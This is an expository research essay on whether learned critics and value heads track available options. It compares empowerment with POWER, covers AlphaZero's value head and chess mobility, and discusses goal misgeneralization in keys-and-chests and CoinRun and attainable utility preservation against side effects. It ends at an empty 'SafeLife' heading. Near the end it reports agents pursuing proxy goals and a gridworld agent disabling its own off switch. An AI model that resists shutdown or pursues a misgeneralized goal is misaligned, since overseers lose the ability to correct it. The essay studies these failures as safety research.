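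Even where these assumptions hold, the bound can be very loose. With four rooms that the agent reaches reliably, it guarantees an average of at least 0.69, while the true average is about 2.06. With 1,024 rooms, it guarantees 3.4, while the true average is about 104. The gap widens partly because the assumed variance grows with the number of rooms. In small test environments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound became tighter as the agent's control over outcomes improved and looser as the number of outcomes grew.

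### When more bits bring less reward

A lower bound doesn't guarantee that the state with more bits gives more reward. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two outcomes, each of which the agent can reach with certainty, to a state with three outcomes that it can't reach with certainty. In the second state, the agent reaches the outcome it aims for 23 times in 30 and each of the other two 3.5 times in 30. The two certain outcomes give 1 bit of empowerment and the three uncertain ones give about 0.57 bits. Yet the average reward of the best skill is about 0.80 with two outcomes and 0.95 with three.

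This reversal depends partly on how the rewards are scaled. Their variance equals the number of outcomes in each case, so rewards vary more in the state with three outcomes. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the averages become 0.56 and 0.55, and the reversal disappears. With uniform rewards, POWER is also slightly higher for the two certain outcomes, at 0.667 compared with 0.663.

But the general point still holds if the example changes slightly. If the agent hits its target 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the three outcomes have a POWER of 0.675 and only 0.66 bits of empowerment. That is more POWER than the two certain outcomes have, but less empowerment. Unreliability lowers empowerment more because an occasional miss makes it harder to infer which outcome the agent was aiming at, while it reduces the agent's reward only by the difference between the intended outcome and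 the one it reached.

In continuous spaces, the gap between empowerment and the reward gained by choosing can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any of 1,024 positions within one millimetre and its sensor can distinguish them, so its empowerment is 10 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing the best position increases the reward by at most 0.001. Adding more distinguishable positions within that millimetre increases empowerment without limit but does not raise this maximum gain. Ji and colleagues prove this for any reward that changes smoothly with position. A coarser sensor would remove most of the bits, but empowerment would then depend heavily on the choice of sensor.

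The remaining counterexamples drop the assumption that rewards vary equally in every direction. Suppose each task draws one random number and uses it as the reward in all 1,024 rooms. The agent has 10 bits of control over where it ends up but no reason to prefer one room to another, so its option premium is zero. In the general form of the theorem, the guarantee shrinks as rewards vary less in their least variable direction, and it vanishes if they don't vary at all in that direction.

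Critics are usually trained on rewards that are uneven in this way. In a chess game or a robot task, nearly all differences between reachable states are irrelevant to the score.

### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, approach the same gap by adding goals to the information measure. They consider a person whose goal is one of N equally likely candidates and a robot that doesn't know which. Their measure of attainment, which comes from Heitzig and Potham, rises with the probability that the person would reach each goal if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path of states that follows. They prove this chain:

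$$\text{floor from attainment} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{information from actual actions} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

The derivation of the floor uses an observer who watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If no path can satisfy two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the floor is 0.53 bits. If the person is certain to achieve whichever of the N goals they want, the floor is log₂ N bits, the most that anyone could learn about the goal.

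The goal can affect the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. The person's actual behaviour is one of the ways of acting that empowerment maximises over. Empowerment here covers the whole path and lets the person react to what happens along the way. This makes it close to the repaired version Turner and colleagues had in mind, but without their restriction to fixed policies.

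The chain runs only upward from attainment, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain their goals. Two examples show this. In both, a person has four possible goals, three steps and a board of seven useless switches. If the robot blocks all progress toward the goals but leaves the switches free, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, although every goal is out of reach and goal revelation is zero. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach the goals, there are only 13 paths: one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all. Empowerment falls to 3.70 bits, but goal revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits and the person can attain every goal. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore leave the switches free and block the goals.

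The other example has high goal revelation without attainment. A person has two goals and succeeds 90% of the time, and failures look the same whichever goal the person had, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the swap, but the person's success rate is zero.

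That failure occurs only if the person keeps acting as though the connections were right. An agent that retrained after the swap would learn to press the other button, and ordinary POWER, which assumes optimal behaviour, would not change. A critic's score should drop at first, because the critic predicts the current policy's returns, and then recover as the policy adapts.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that they had not designed to produce a failure. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a person chose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and an attainment floor of 0.274 bits.

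| Measures compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Same best state out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.58 | not reported |

Goal revelation and empowerment agreed on the best state about half the time, which the paper compares to the frequency of heads in a coin flip. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time. Disagreements were also mild, since the state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

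The correlation of 0.58 is the most relevant to learned values. In this simulation, the floor ranks states by the average chance of reaching a goal when the person acts as well as possible. POWER ranks them the same way if each task gives a reward of 1 for a single outcome and the person then stays there. These figures are therefore a comparison of POWER with empowerment across 50,000 states, and they show a clear but loose relationship.

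The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation would probably be weaker in realistic environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their set-up favours agreement between the two, because every outcome is a goal and nothing is miswired. Even so, the correlation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### Learned values and empowerment

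When Ji and colleagues used empowerment as the reward, the Q-values their agent learned were estimates of its discounted future empowerment. With any other reward, TD learning does not train the critic to measure information. Learned value and empowerment may still rise together, but small changes to the hub and the corridor are enough to stop them from doing so. The table assumes four equally common tasks, an actor that knows the current task, and a horizon of one step.

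| Situation | Empowerment | Value averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, a different room pays in each task | 2 bits | 1 |
| Same hub, plus seven switches that no task rewards | 3.46 bits | 1 |
| Hub, room 1 pays in every task | 2 bits | 1 |
| Corridor to room 1, a different room pays in each task | 0 bits | 0.25 |
| Corridor to room 1, which pays in every task | 0 bits | 1 |

A simple test is to add controllable but worthless features, like the switches, to an environment and train the critic there until it is accurate. Its scores should not rise. If they do, the critic may be responding to the number of distinguishable outcomes, although unfamiliar or cluttered observations could also raise the scores.

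A fair comparison would also use effective empowerment, just as POWER for an imperfect agent is a fairer standard for a critic than ordinary POWER. If a critic's scores merely rise with the number of reachable outcomes, they are correlated with empowerment, but calling them an estimate of empowerment is a much stronger claim.

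## AlphaZero: a value head that came to track mobility in chess

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the value head's scores came to depend on mobility, a rough count of what a side's pieces can do next. A critic trained on many tasks might score states with many options highly because different tasks call for different options. That explanation doesn't apply to AlphaZero, whose task never changes. In every game it plays against itself, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value head is also trained on full game results, so the errors that TD learning can introduce don't arise.

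### Mobility in hand-made evaluations

Programmers gave credit for mobility long before a network learned to. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position by adding up White's advantages over Black:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each Δ stands for White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn. M counts legal moves, and its weight of 0.1, which Shannon describes as a rough estimate, makes ten extra moves worth as much as a pawn. A typical position has about 30 legal moves.

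In the same year, Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, checked the idea against master games. For the 380 games in which neither player had won material by move 20, Slater compared White's average result with M, now meaning White's lead in legal moves on a scale from −1 to 1. The average result roughly followed the line 0.086 + 1.658M. A lead of 0.1 predicts an average result of about 0.25, close to the 0.27 that Slater found for White when a pawn ahead at that stage. The line can hold only for modest leads, since above M = 0.55 it predicts an average result greater than 1, the score for a win.

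In another set of 78 games that one side won by move 40, the winners had more legal moves, and their lead grew as the game went on. This could mean that mobility wins games, or that players who are winning for other reasons end up with more moves. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* accepts that mobility, under several definitions, correlates highly with winning, but disputes that it is fundamental.

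The number of legal moves is also a crude measure of mobility. Many legal moves are pointless, and a player in check usually has only a few legal replies. A program that maximised its lead in legal moves would waste moves on checks that achieve nothing.

### How Stockfish scores mobility

McGrath and colleagues took their measure of mobility from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. The source code of Stockfish 12, archived by Debian, shows how a mobility score works, though version 8 may differ in its details.

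For each knight, bishop, rook and queen, the program counts the squares the piece attacks inside a "mobility area". This area leaves out squares that enemy pawns control. It also leaves out squares occupied by the side's own king, queen, pieces that shield the king from attack, and pawns that are blocked or have barely advanced.

A table then converts each count into a bonus. In the middlegame, a knight gets −62 with no squares, −12 with two and 33 with all eight, in the engine's internal units. The first two squares add 50 and the next six add only 45, so the bonus levels off, much as POWER does when rewards are uniform. The program adds up the bonuses for each side, blends the middlegame and endgame figures by stage of the game, and takes the difference.

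Suppose a knight has eight legal moves, but enemy pawns guard three of the squares. Shannon's formula counts all eight moves, while Stockfish counts five squares and gives a bonus of 13 instead of the 33 it gives for eight. Stockfish ignores king and pawn moves, but it can count a square where the knight protects a friendly bishop, even though the knight can't move there. The score therefore includes a programmer's judgement about which squares are worth attacking. It also covers only one move ahead for each piece, unlike empowerment, which in a deterministic world counts the states an agent can reach after a chosen number of steps.

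### Predicting the value head from six concepts

McGrath and colleagues saved copies of AlphaZero's network over a million training steps. They gave each copy positions from human games, recorded the value head's score v, and looked for the weights that best predicted it from six Stockfish concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_6c_6 + b)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value head's output. Each concept c is a difference between the two sides, divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are comparable. If b were zero and mobility had a weight of 0.3, for example, a mobility lead of one standard deviation in an otherwise level position would raise the prediction from 0 to about 0.29.

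In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report fitting the weights on 100,000 positions and testing them on another 30,000. They minimised the absolute error because minimising the squared error systematically underestimated the value of pieces. They first predicted v from piece counts alone, and after 128,000 training steps the weights came close to the conventional piece values. This suggests the method can recover something real about how the network scores positions.

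The results for the six concepts come from three separate training runs:

| Concept | What Stockfish measures | Weight in predicting AlphaZero's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, with values that depend on the stage of the game | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of a side's own half | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
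| Mobility | Squares that the pieces attack | Differs from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grows substantially from 32,000 |
| King safety | Attackers near the king, pawn shelter and similar features | Same as mobility |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns about to attack a stronger piece, and so on | Same as mobility |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops | Small at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

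The paper plots these weights as curves with 95% confidence intervals. Mobility came later than material but still early, since AlphaZero had completed about 3% of its training at 32,000 steps.

In the preprint, unlike the published version, material starts to matter at 16,000 steps, and space emerges late with a fairly low weight. In both versions, mobility, king safety and threats matter from 32,000 steps. The preprint also includes a second training run, but only to repeat a different analysis, which tests whether the network's internal layers contain the concepts. The published intervals across three runs are therefore the better evidence on the value head.

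Space is itself a count of available squares, so the value head may have begun to respond to something like options before an effect of mobility appeared. Slater found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, though using a different definition of space. When two inputs are correlated, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy, so the separate weights for space and mobility are less certain than their combined effect.

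The timing is also uncertain, because mobility could appear later than material even if the network learned both at the same time. In an untrained network, none of the six weights differs significantly from zero. As the value head learns to give more decisive scores, all the weights can grow together, and a small weight will take longer to stand out from the noise. Dividing mobility's weight by material's at each checkpoint would help show whether the network learned mobility later or whether mobility's weight only took longer to detect.

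Some independent evidence supports the order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the network had a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik's comments fit the curves for material and king safety, but he said little about mobility as a count of squares.

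### What the network computes and what the value head uses

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict each concept from the activity in each layer of the network. Mobility became much easier to predict at around 32,000 steps, about when its weight in the value regression began to rise.

The preprint breaks down the trained network's activity without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. Some of the resulting patterns resemble maps of possible moves. One shows a player's diagonal moves, up to three squares long in the first layer and longer in later layers. Another, in the third layer, appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square.

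A network with such maps has the information needed to compute a mobility score. But the policy head shares these layers and can't choose a move without information about which moves are possible, so the maps would probably be there even if the value head didn't use them. Information about imbalance, for example, is present in the early layers, but McGrath and colleagues couldn't recover it from the last shared layer, and imbalance has almost no weight in predicting the value.

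### Other explanations for the weight

The regression shows a correlation, and mobility tends to come with other advantages. A side with a queen against a knight is ahead in material and usually attacks more squares. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained the system on nine variants of chess and expected that changing how pieces move would change how much they are worth. If a queen is valuable largely because it can go to so many squares, the weight on material already includes some of the value of having options. The weight on mobility would then understate how much options matter.

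The regression could also overstate mobility's weight, because it leaves out several of Stockfish's other concepts, including pawn structure, passed pawns and a separate score for rooks. A rook on an open file attacks more squares than one behind its own pawns, and Stockfish gives it a separate bonus for being on that file. Without a term for the rook's position, the regression may attribute the full value of the open file to mobility.

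The usual remedy is to change one feature and leave the rest alone, but this is difficult on a chessboard. Giving a bishop more squares may require moving a pawn, which could expose the king or weaken another pawn. The preprint also discusses changing the network's internal activity directly. This would test whether the network uses the activity that seems to encode a concept, but it might push the network into states that never occur in normal play, where its output could be meaningless.

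All six concepts come from human chess theory, so the value head may rely on something that correlates with mobility but that people have no name for. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* addresses this problem by searching the network for chess knowledge that people don't yet have.

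Self-capture chess, one of the variants that Tomašev and colleagues studied, could allow a more direct test. Players may capture their own pieces, which adds many legal moves. Most of these are presumably bad, so adding them is like adding worthless switches to the hub, although AlphaZero did use the new moves in a large share of its games. A researcher could repeat the regression on this variant with the raw number of legal moves as a seventh concept. If the value head responds to useful options, the extra captures should raise its score only in positions where one of them is a good move.

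### Why more moves help when the goal is fixed

Mobility would have no value of its own for perfect players. Shannon points out that an exact evaluation of a chess position has only three possible results: won, drawn or lost. A player with one winning move therefore gains nothing from having a second. Two players with unlimited intellect would know the result from the starting position, and one would resign or offer a draw before either had moved.

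AlphaZero's value head predicts the results of games between imperfect players. During training, each side ran 800 simulated continuations before a move, and the program added randomness so that the games would vary. A player in such a game can't foresee every threat, and spare moves serve as insurance. Suppose each available move has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting the opponent's next threat, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 88% with 20 moves, 96% with 30 and 98.5% with 40. (Real moves are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the idea.)

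The same formula gave the POWER of a state leading to n rooms when each room had a 1 in 10 chance of containing a reward. That calculation averaged over reward functions, whereas in chess the goal is always to win, and the uncertainty comes from what the opponent will do and what the player has failed to calculate. A learned value can thus rise with the number of options without any averaging over goals. If a multi-task critic favours states with many options, the variety of tasks may therefore not be the cause. To find out, an experimenter would need to train a second critic on a single task in the same environment.

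The value of mobility in chess also has limits that a general preference for options would not have. Because the score is a difference, taking away the opponent's moves counts as much as gaining one's own. But leaving the opponent with no legal move wins only if it is checkmate, since stalemate is a draw. In some endgames every legal move makes a player's position worse, so the player would rather pass, however many moves are available. Shannon proves that if passing were allowed, White could always get at least a draw. White would play a winning move if there were one and otherwise pass, leaving Black with the same position mirrored and so no winning move either.

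AlphaZero also did not choose among moves more evenly as it came to value mobility. White always has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probability, or 4.32 bits of uncertainty. After a million training steps, the average had fallen to 2.86 bits.

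## Keys, chests and coins: when agents and critics value the means

Mobility helps in most chess positions, so AlphaZero's value head seldom evaluated positions where it was useless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when something useful stops being useful. They trained agents in video games, then changed the games so that the training goal no longer coincided with the things that usually accompanied it. The agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong thing, a failure the paper calls goal misgeneralization.

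### More keys than chests

One of the games is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward. Keys themselves give no reward.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. An agent could concentrate on finding keys, because it would soon come across a chest to open. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened.

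The agent's average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. The drop alone doesn't show how much the extra keys reduced the return, since the number of chests an agent can open may also differ between the two kinds of level.

In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent stayed in an intermediate state because an error in the reward function rewarded it for staying. Here the reward function was correct throughout, but the agent still overvalued the means, or at least acted as if it did.

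### When a key stops being an option

Keys gain value in training because chests follow them, as in the key chain worked through earlier. How much value a key should have depends on how many chests are left. Suppose there are k unused keys and c closed chests, the agent can reach all of them in time, and rewards are not discounted. The agent can then open min(k, c) more chests. Training levels start with more chests than keys, and each opening uses up one of each, so min(k, c) is always k. A critic that counted unused keys would therefore be exactly right on every training level. But in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would predict 10 rewards when only 3 are available.

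A key is a stored option only while there is a chest left to use it on. With three closed chests and one key, the agent can end up with any one chest open or none, which makes four outcomes. A second key raises this to seven and a third to eight, but a fourth adds no more. An agent that collects the fourth key is therefore collecting an object that used to come with options. This is about as close as the experiments come to an agent valuing options past their use, though valuing the object is somewhat different from valuing the options.

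Discounting also penalises the mistake only slightly. Langosco and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.999, at which a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest from 1 to 0.95. If a critic wrongly added 0.05 for a spare key, a detour of up to 48 steps to fetch it would look worthwhile. So even a slight overvaluation of keys could explain the agent's behaviour. The larger risk is that the episode may end before the agent reaches the chest.

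*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper on the same kind of failure, describes a similar case. An agent gathers apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on collision. A shield, like a spare move in chess, is insurance, and it is worthless once no monsters are left. Agents trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, because they had already encountered situations with no monsters left.

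### A critic that scores the wall instead of the coin

Langosco and colleagues inspected the critic only in CoinRun, so these results don't show how the critic scored surplus keys. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. But it missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it wasn't completely indifferent to it.

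To examine the critic, they compared its average scores on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's score, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence, because they often make it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raises or lowers the score. The researchers accept that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

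The critic's scores predicted reward well on the training levels, because an agent near the end wall was about to get the coin. A critic could therefore predict reward from the wall alone, and this prediction fails only when the coin is elsewhere.

Next, they made the end wall permeable. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If it had shared the critic's ranking, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's score peaks just before the agent enters the wall. The critic had apparently learned to score closeness to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

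The critic's score may fall beyond the wall simply because no training episode went past it, and a network can give almost any score to an unfamiliar view. The actor's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it was the same every time.

### How the two can come apart

An actor can ignore the critic that trained it because the critic affects the actor only during training, and only in places the agent visits. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to the wall and 6 to the space beyond it. If training continued in levels with permeable walls, a step through the wall would have a TD error of 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3, and the actor would learn not to take it. Training included no such levels, so it never made the actor's behavior consistent with the critic's values.

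The actor and critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to know whether to accept or reject the current part, but the critic also has to predict future rewards, which depend on how many parts are left.

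In CoinRun, an actor can do well if it sees the next obstacle and tends to go right. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will arrive, and the end wall is a good landmark for that.

Garcin and colleagues measured the difference in agents trained on the Procgen games, which include CoinRun. They gave the actor and critic separate networks. Compared with the features of a shared network, the critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in and 48% less about which action it had just taken. The actor's features held 20% less information about the level and 23% more about the action. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's finding that critics learn to recognise individual levels.

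This is only a suggestive explanation of the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their layers, so they must have used many of the same features differently. Sharing layers can also cause problems. According to Bista, the shared layers may become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions when the critic's errors dominate training, and the critic may become inaccurate when the actor dominates.

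The agent's behaviour with keys is therefore weak evidence about its critic. An agent might gather surplus keys even though the critic that trained it now scores them as worthless, or ignore keys that its critic overvalues. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

### How much variety prevents the failure

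Agents in these experiments trained on 100,000 generated levels. The levels were varied, but the goal and its stand-in never differed in them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agents did far better at getting it on test levels, and larger percentages helped more.

A little variation of the right kind is not always enough, though. In another maze game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

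In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare levels may fail to correct an agent, and test a remedy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and collecting every key lowers an agent's return by 0.5 on levels with surplus keys but doesn't affect it on other levels. If surplus-key levels make up 1% of training, the agent's average return falls by 0.005. Training could easily stop with an error of that size.

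The remedy is to have an adversary choose training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on a level. In the example, the adversary would always pick surplus-key levels, raising the agent's average loss from 0.005 to 0.5. An agent that minimises its regret against the worst choice of levels follows the minimax-regret rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for agents that can see the whole level, a policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of those levels.

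They tested this in three small grid environments, including a new version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. In both kinds of level, the agent could open at most three chests, and the episode ended once it had opened three or after 128 steps. The available reward was therefore much more similar between the two kinds of level than it may have been in the original game.

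| How the training levels are chosen | Result on levels with surplus keys |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed mix | Poor until surplus-key levels make up about 10% of the mix |
| By an adversary that knows the best possible return | Good at every share above zero that they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000 |
| By the same adversary, estimating the best return from the agent's past results | Worse than choosing at random |

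The adversary in the last two rows uses ACCEL, a method that stores high-regret levels and makes small edits to them to produce more. In the main experiments, the edits could not change how many keys and chests a level had. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that turned ordinary levels into ones that separate the two goals, the method could prevent the failure even if the original mix contained no such levels.

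The method in the third row fails because its adversary estimates regret by treating the highest return the agent has ever had on a level as the best possible return. If an agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, the estimated regret is close to zero, while the true regret may be nearly two chests. The adversary then passes over the levels the agent most needs. The adversary in the second row avoids this by calculating the best return exactly, which requires checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This is practical in a maze of 13 by 13 cells but in few other environments.

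Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network's predictions might improve the estimates. Surprisingly, a critic that overvalued keys could help, because it would predict a high return on a level full of keys, the agent would fall short of it, and the adversary would choose that level for training.

It is less clear why Keys and Chests needed about 10% when 2% made such a difference in CoinRun. One likely reason is that the mistake loses less reward in Keys and Chests. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward. An agent that collects spare keys first and still gets to a chest on the last of 128 steps gets 0.88 of the reward after discounting, so training has less to correct unless the agent runs out of time. The two experiments also used different games and training set-ups, which makes the percentages hard to compare.

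### A liking, a habit or a visual shortcut

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this partly because it encounters keys more often than rewards. They don't claim this is the only goal that fits its behaviour, and at least three explanations are consistent with it.

The agent may have learned to value holding keys whether or not there are chests for them, which would be a case of a reinforced means becoming an end. The evidence for this would be stronger if the agent gave up something substantial for a spare key, but with so little discounting it mostly gave up time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reward in its mazes, with 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, so a ten-step detour cancels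 the reward for reaching the goal. If an agent trained on scarce keys under such a reward still made long detours for useless ones, it would be harder to dismiss the detours as a mistake that loses little reward.

The agent may instead have a habit that suits levels where keys are scarce. The rule "go to the nearest key and open any chest on the way" works well in the training levels, and an agent could follow it without representing the value of keys at all. In the follow-up, agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did poorly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, which fits this explanation. Agents thus do poorly when keys become scarcer as well as when they become more plentiful, as one would expect if they fit their routines to the supply of keys in training. But how much agents value keys could also depend on that supply.

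The third possibility is that the agent follows a visual shortcut and heads for anything that looks like a key. The best evidence for this is that it tries to reach its own inventory, which no sensible plan for opening chests would include. Langosco and colleagues also found a visual shortcut in another game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was following colour more than shape.

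The follow-up suggests that confusion about the inventory doesn't fully explain the behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a grid with separate layers for keys in the maze and keys in hand, so the two never looked alike. Agents that did badly on the test levels still tended to carry more keys. An attraction to keys in the maze remains a possible explanation.

The critic could help separate these explanations if someone repeated the 950-image comparison with keys. The images would all show an agent at the same distance from the nearest chest, and would differ only in the number and location of the keys. A key is useful if it still has a chest to open, and spare otherwise.

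| What the critic has learned | Add a useful key in hand | Add a spare key in hand | Add a key sealed behind walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forecast reward accurately | Score rises | No change | No change |
| To count keys the agent has or can get | Score rises | Score rises | No change |
| To respond to the look of keys | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |

The follow-up's version of the game would suit this test. Its random walls sometimes seal off a key, so a critic trained there has had some chance to learn that such keys are worthless. The program that finds the best possible return would also supply correct values to compare with the critic's.

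If the critic's scores matched the first row but the actor kept collecting spare keys, the problem would be in the actor, most likely a habit. A result in the second row would be harder to interpret. Counting keys gives an accurate forecast in levels where keys are scarce, so the critic might merely be applying the same rule in levels where it no longer holds.

An experimenter could test whether the actor shares the critic's error by moving a spare key further away and recording when the agent stops going for it. With one chest left and a discount rate of 0.999, a critic that adds 0.01 for a spare key implies a limit of 9 steps, and one that adds 0.05 implies a limit of 48. If the agent's limit rises and falls with the critic's score from level to level, the actor and critic probably share a valuation of keys. An agent that fetches every spare key at any distance, whatever the critic's score,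 is more likely to be following a habit.

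## SafeLife: a learned value for a random goal as a measure of kept options

In the experiments so far, researchers checked whether critics trained for other purposes also reflected how many options a state leaves open. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) deliberately uses a critic to measure options. The critic learns values for an arbitrary goal, and the agent is penalized whenever an action changes how well it could pursue that goal. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, meaning damage to things the task's reward function doesn't cover, such as furniture a robot breaks while crossing a room.

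### Penalising changes in attainable value

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the penalised reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

R is the reward for the task, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Q_i(s, a) is the optimal Q-value of action a in state s for one of n auxiliary reward functions. In practice, a learned Q-function is used in place of the optimal one.

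Suppose an agent in a hall can enter room A or room B and stay there. Under auxiliary goal 1, the reward per step is 0.2 in room A and 0.9 in room B. Under goal 2, it is 0.6 in room A and 0.3 in room B. The hall gives no reward under either goal. Room C would give 1.0 per step under goal 1 and 0.8 under goal 2, but it is locked, and the agent can take the key only now. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing for one step is worth 7.29 for goal 1 and 4.86 for goal 2.

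| Action | Change for goal 1 | Change for goal 2 | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut door B, which takes one step to undo | −0.73 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Bolt door B permanently | −5.67 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Take the key to room C | +0.81 | +1.62 | 0.12 |

Bolting the door changes the value nearly eight times as much as shutting it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove more generally that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, the discount rate in their experiments, the bound is 2.9 for three steps, whereas an irreversible change can shift a value by up to 33.

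### Five small gridworlds

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli first tried the method in five gridworlds, each built around one kind of unwanted behaviour. By default, they used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

An ordinary agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a pedestrian and disabled its own off switch, each in a different level. The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five levels. In the crate level, a simpler version needed only about five auxiliary goals.

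Random goals contain no information about crates. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "leave the crate alone". The paper therefore takes the small number needed as evidence that optimal values for different goals are correlated.

### The SafeLife experiments

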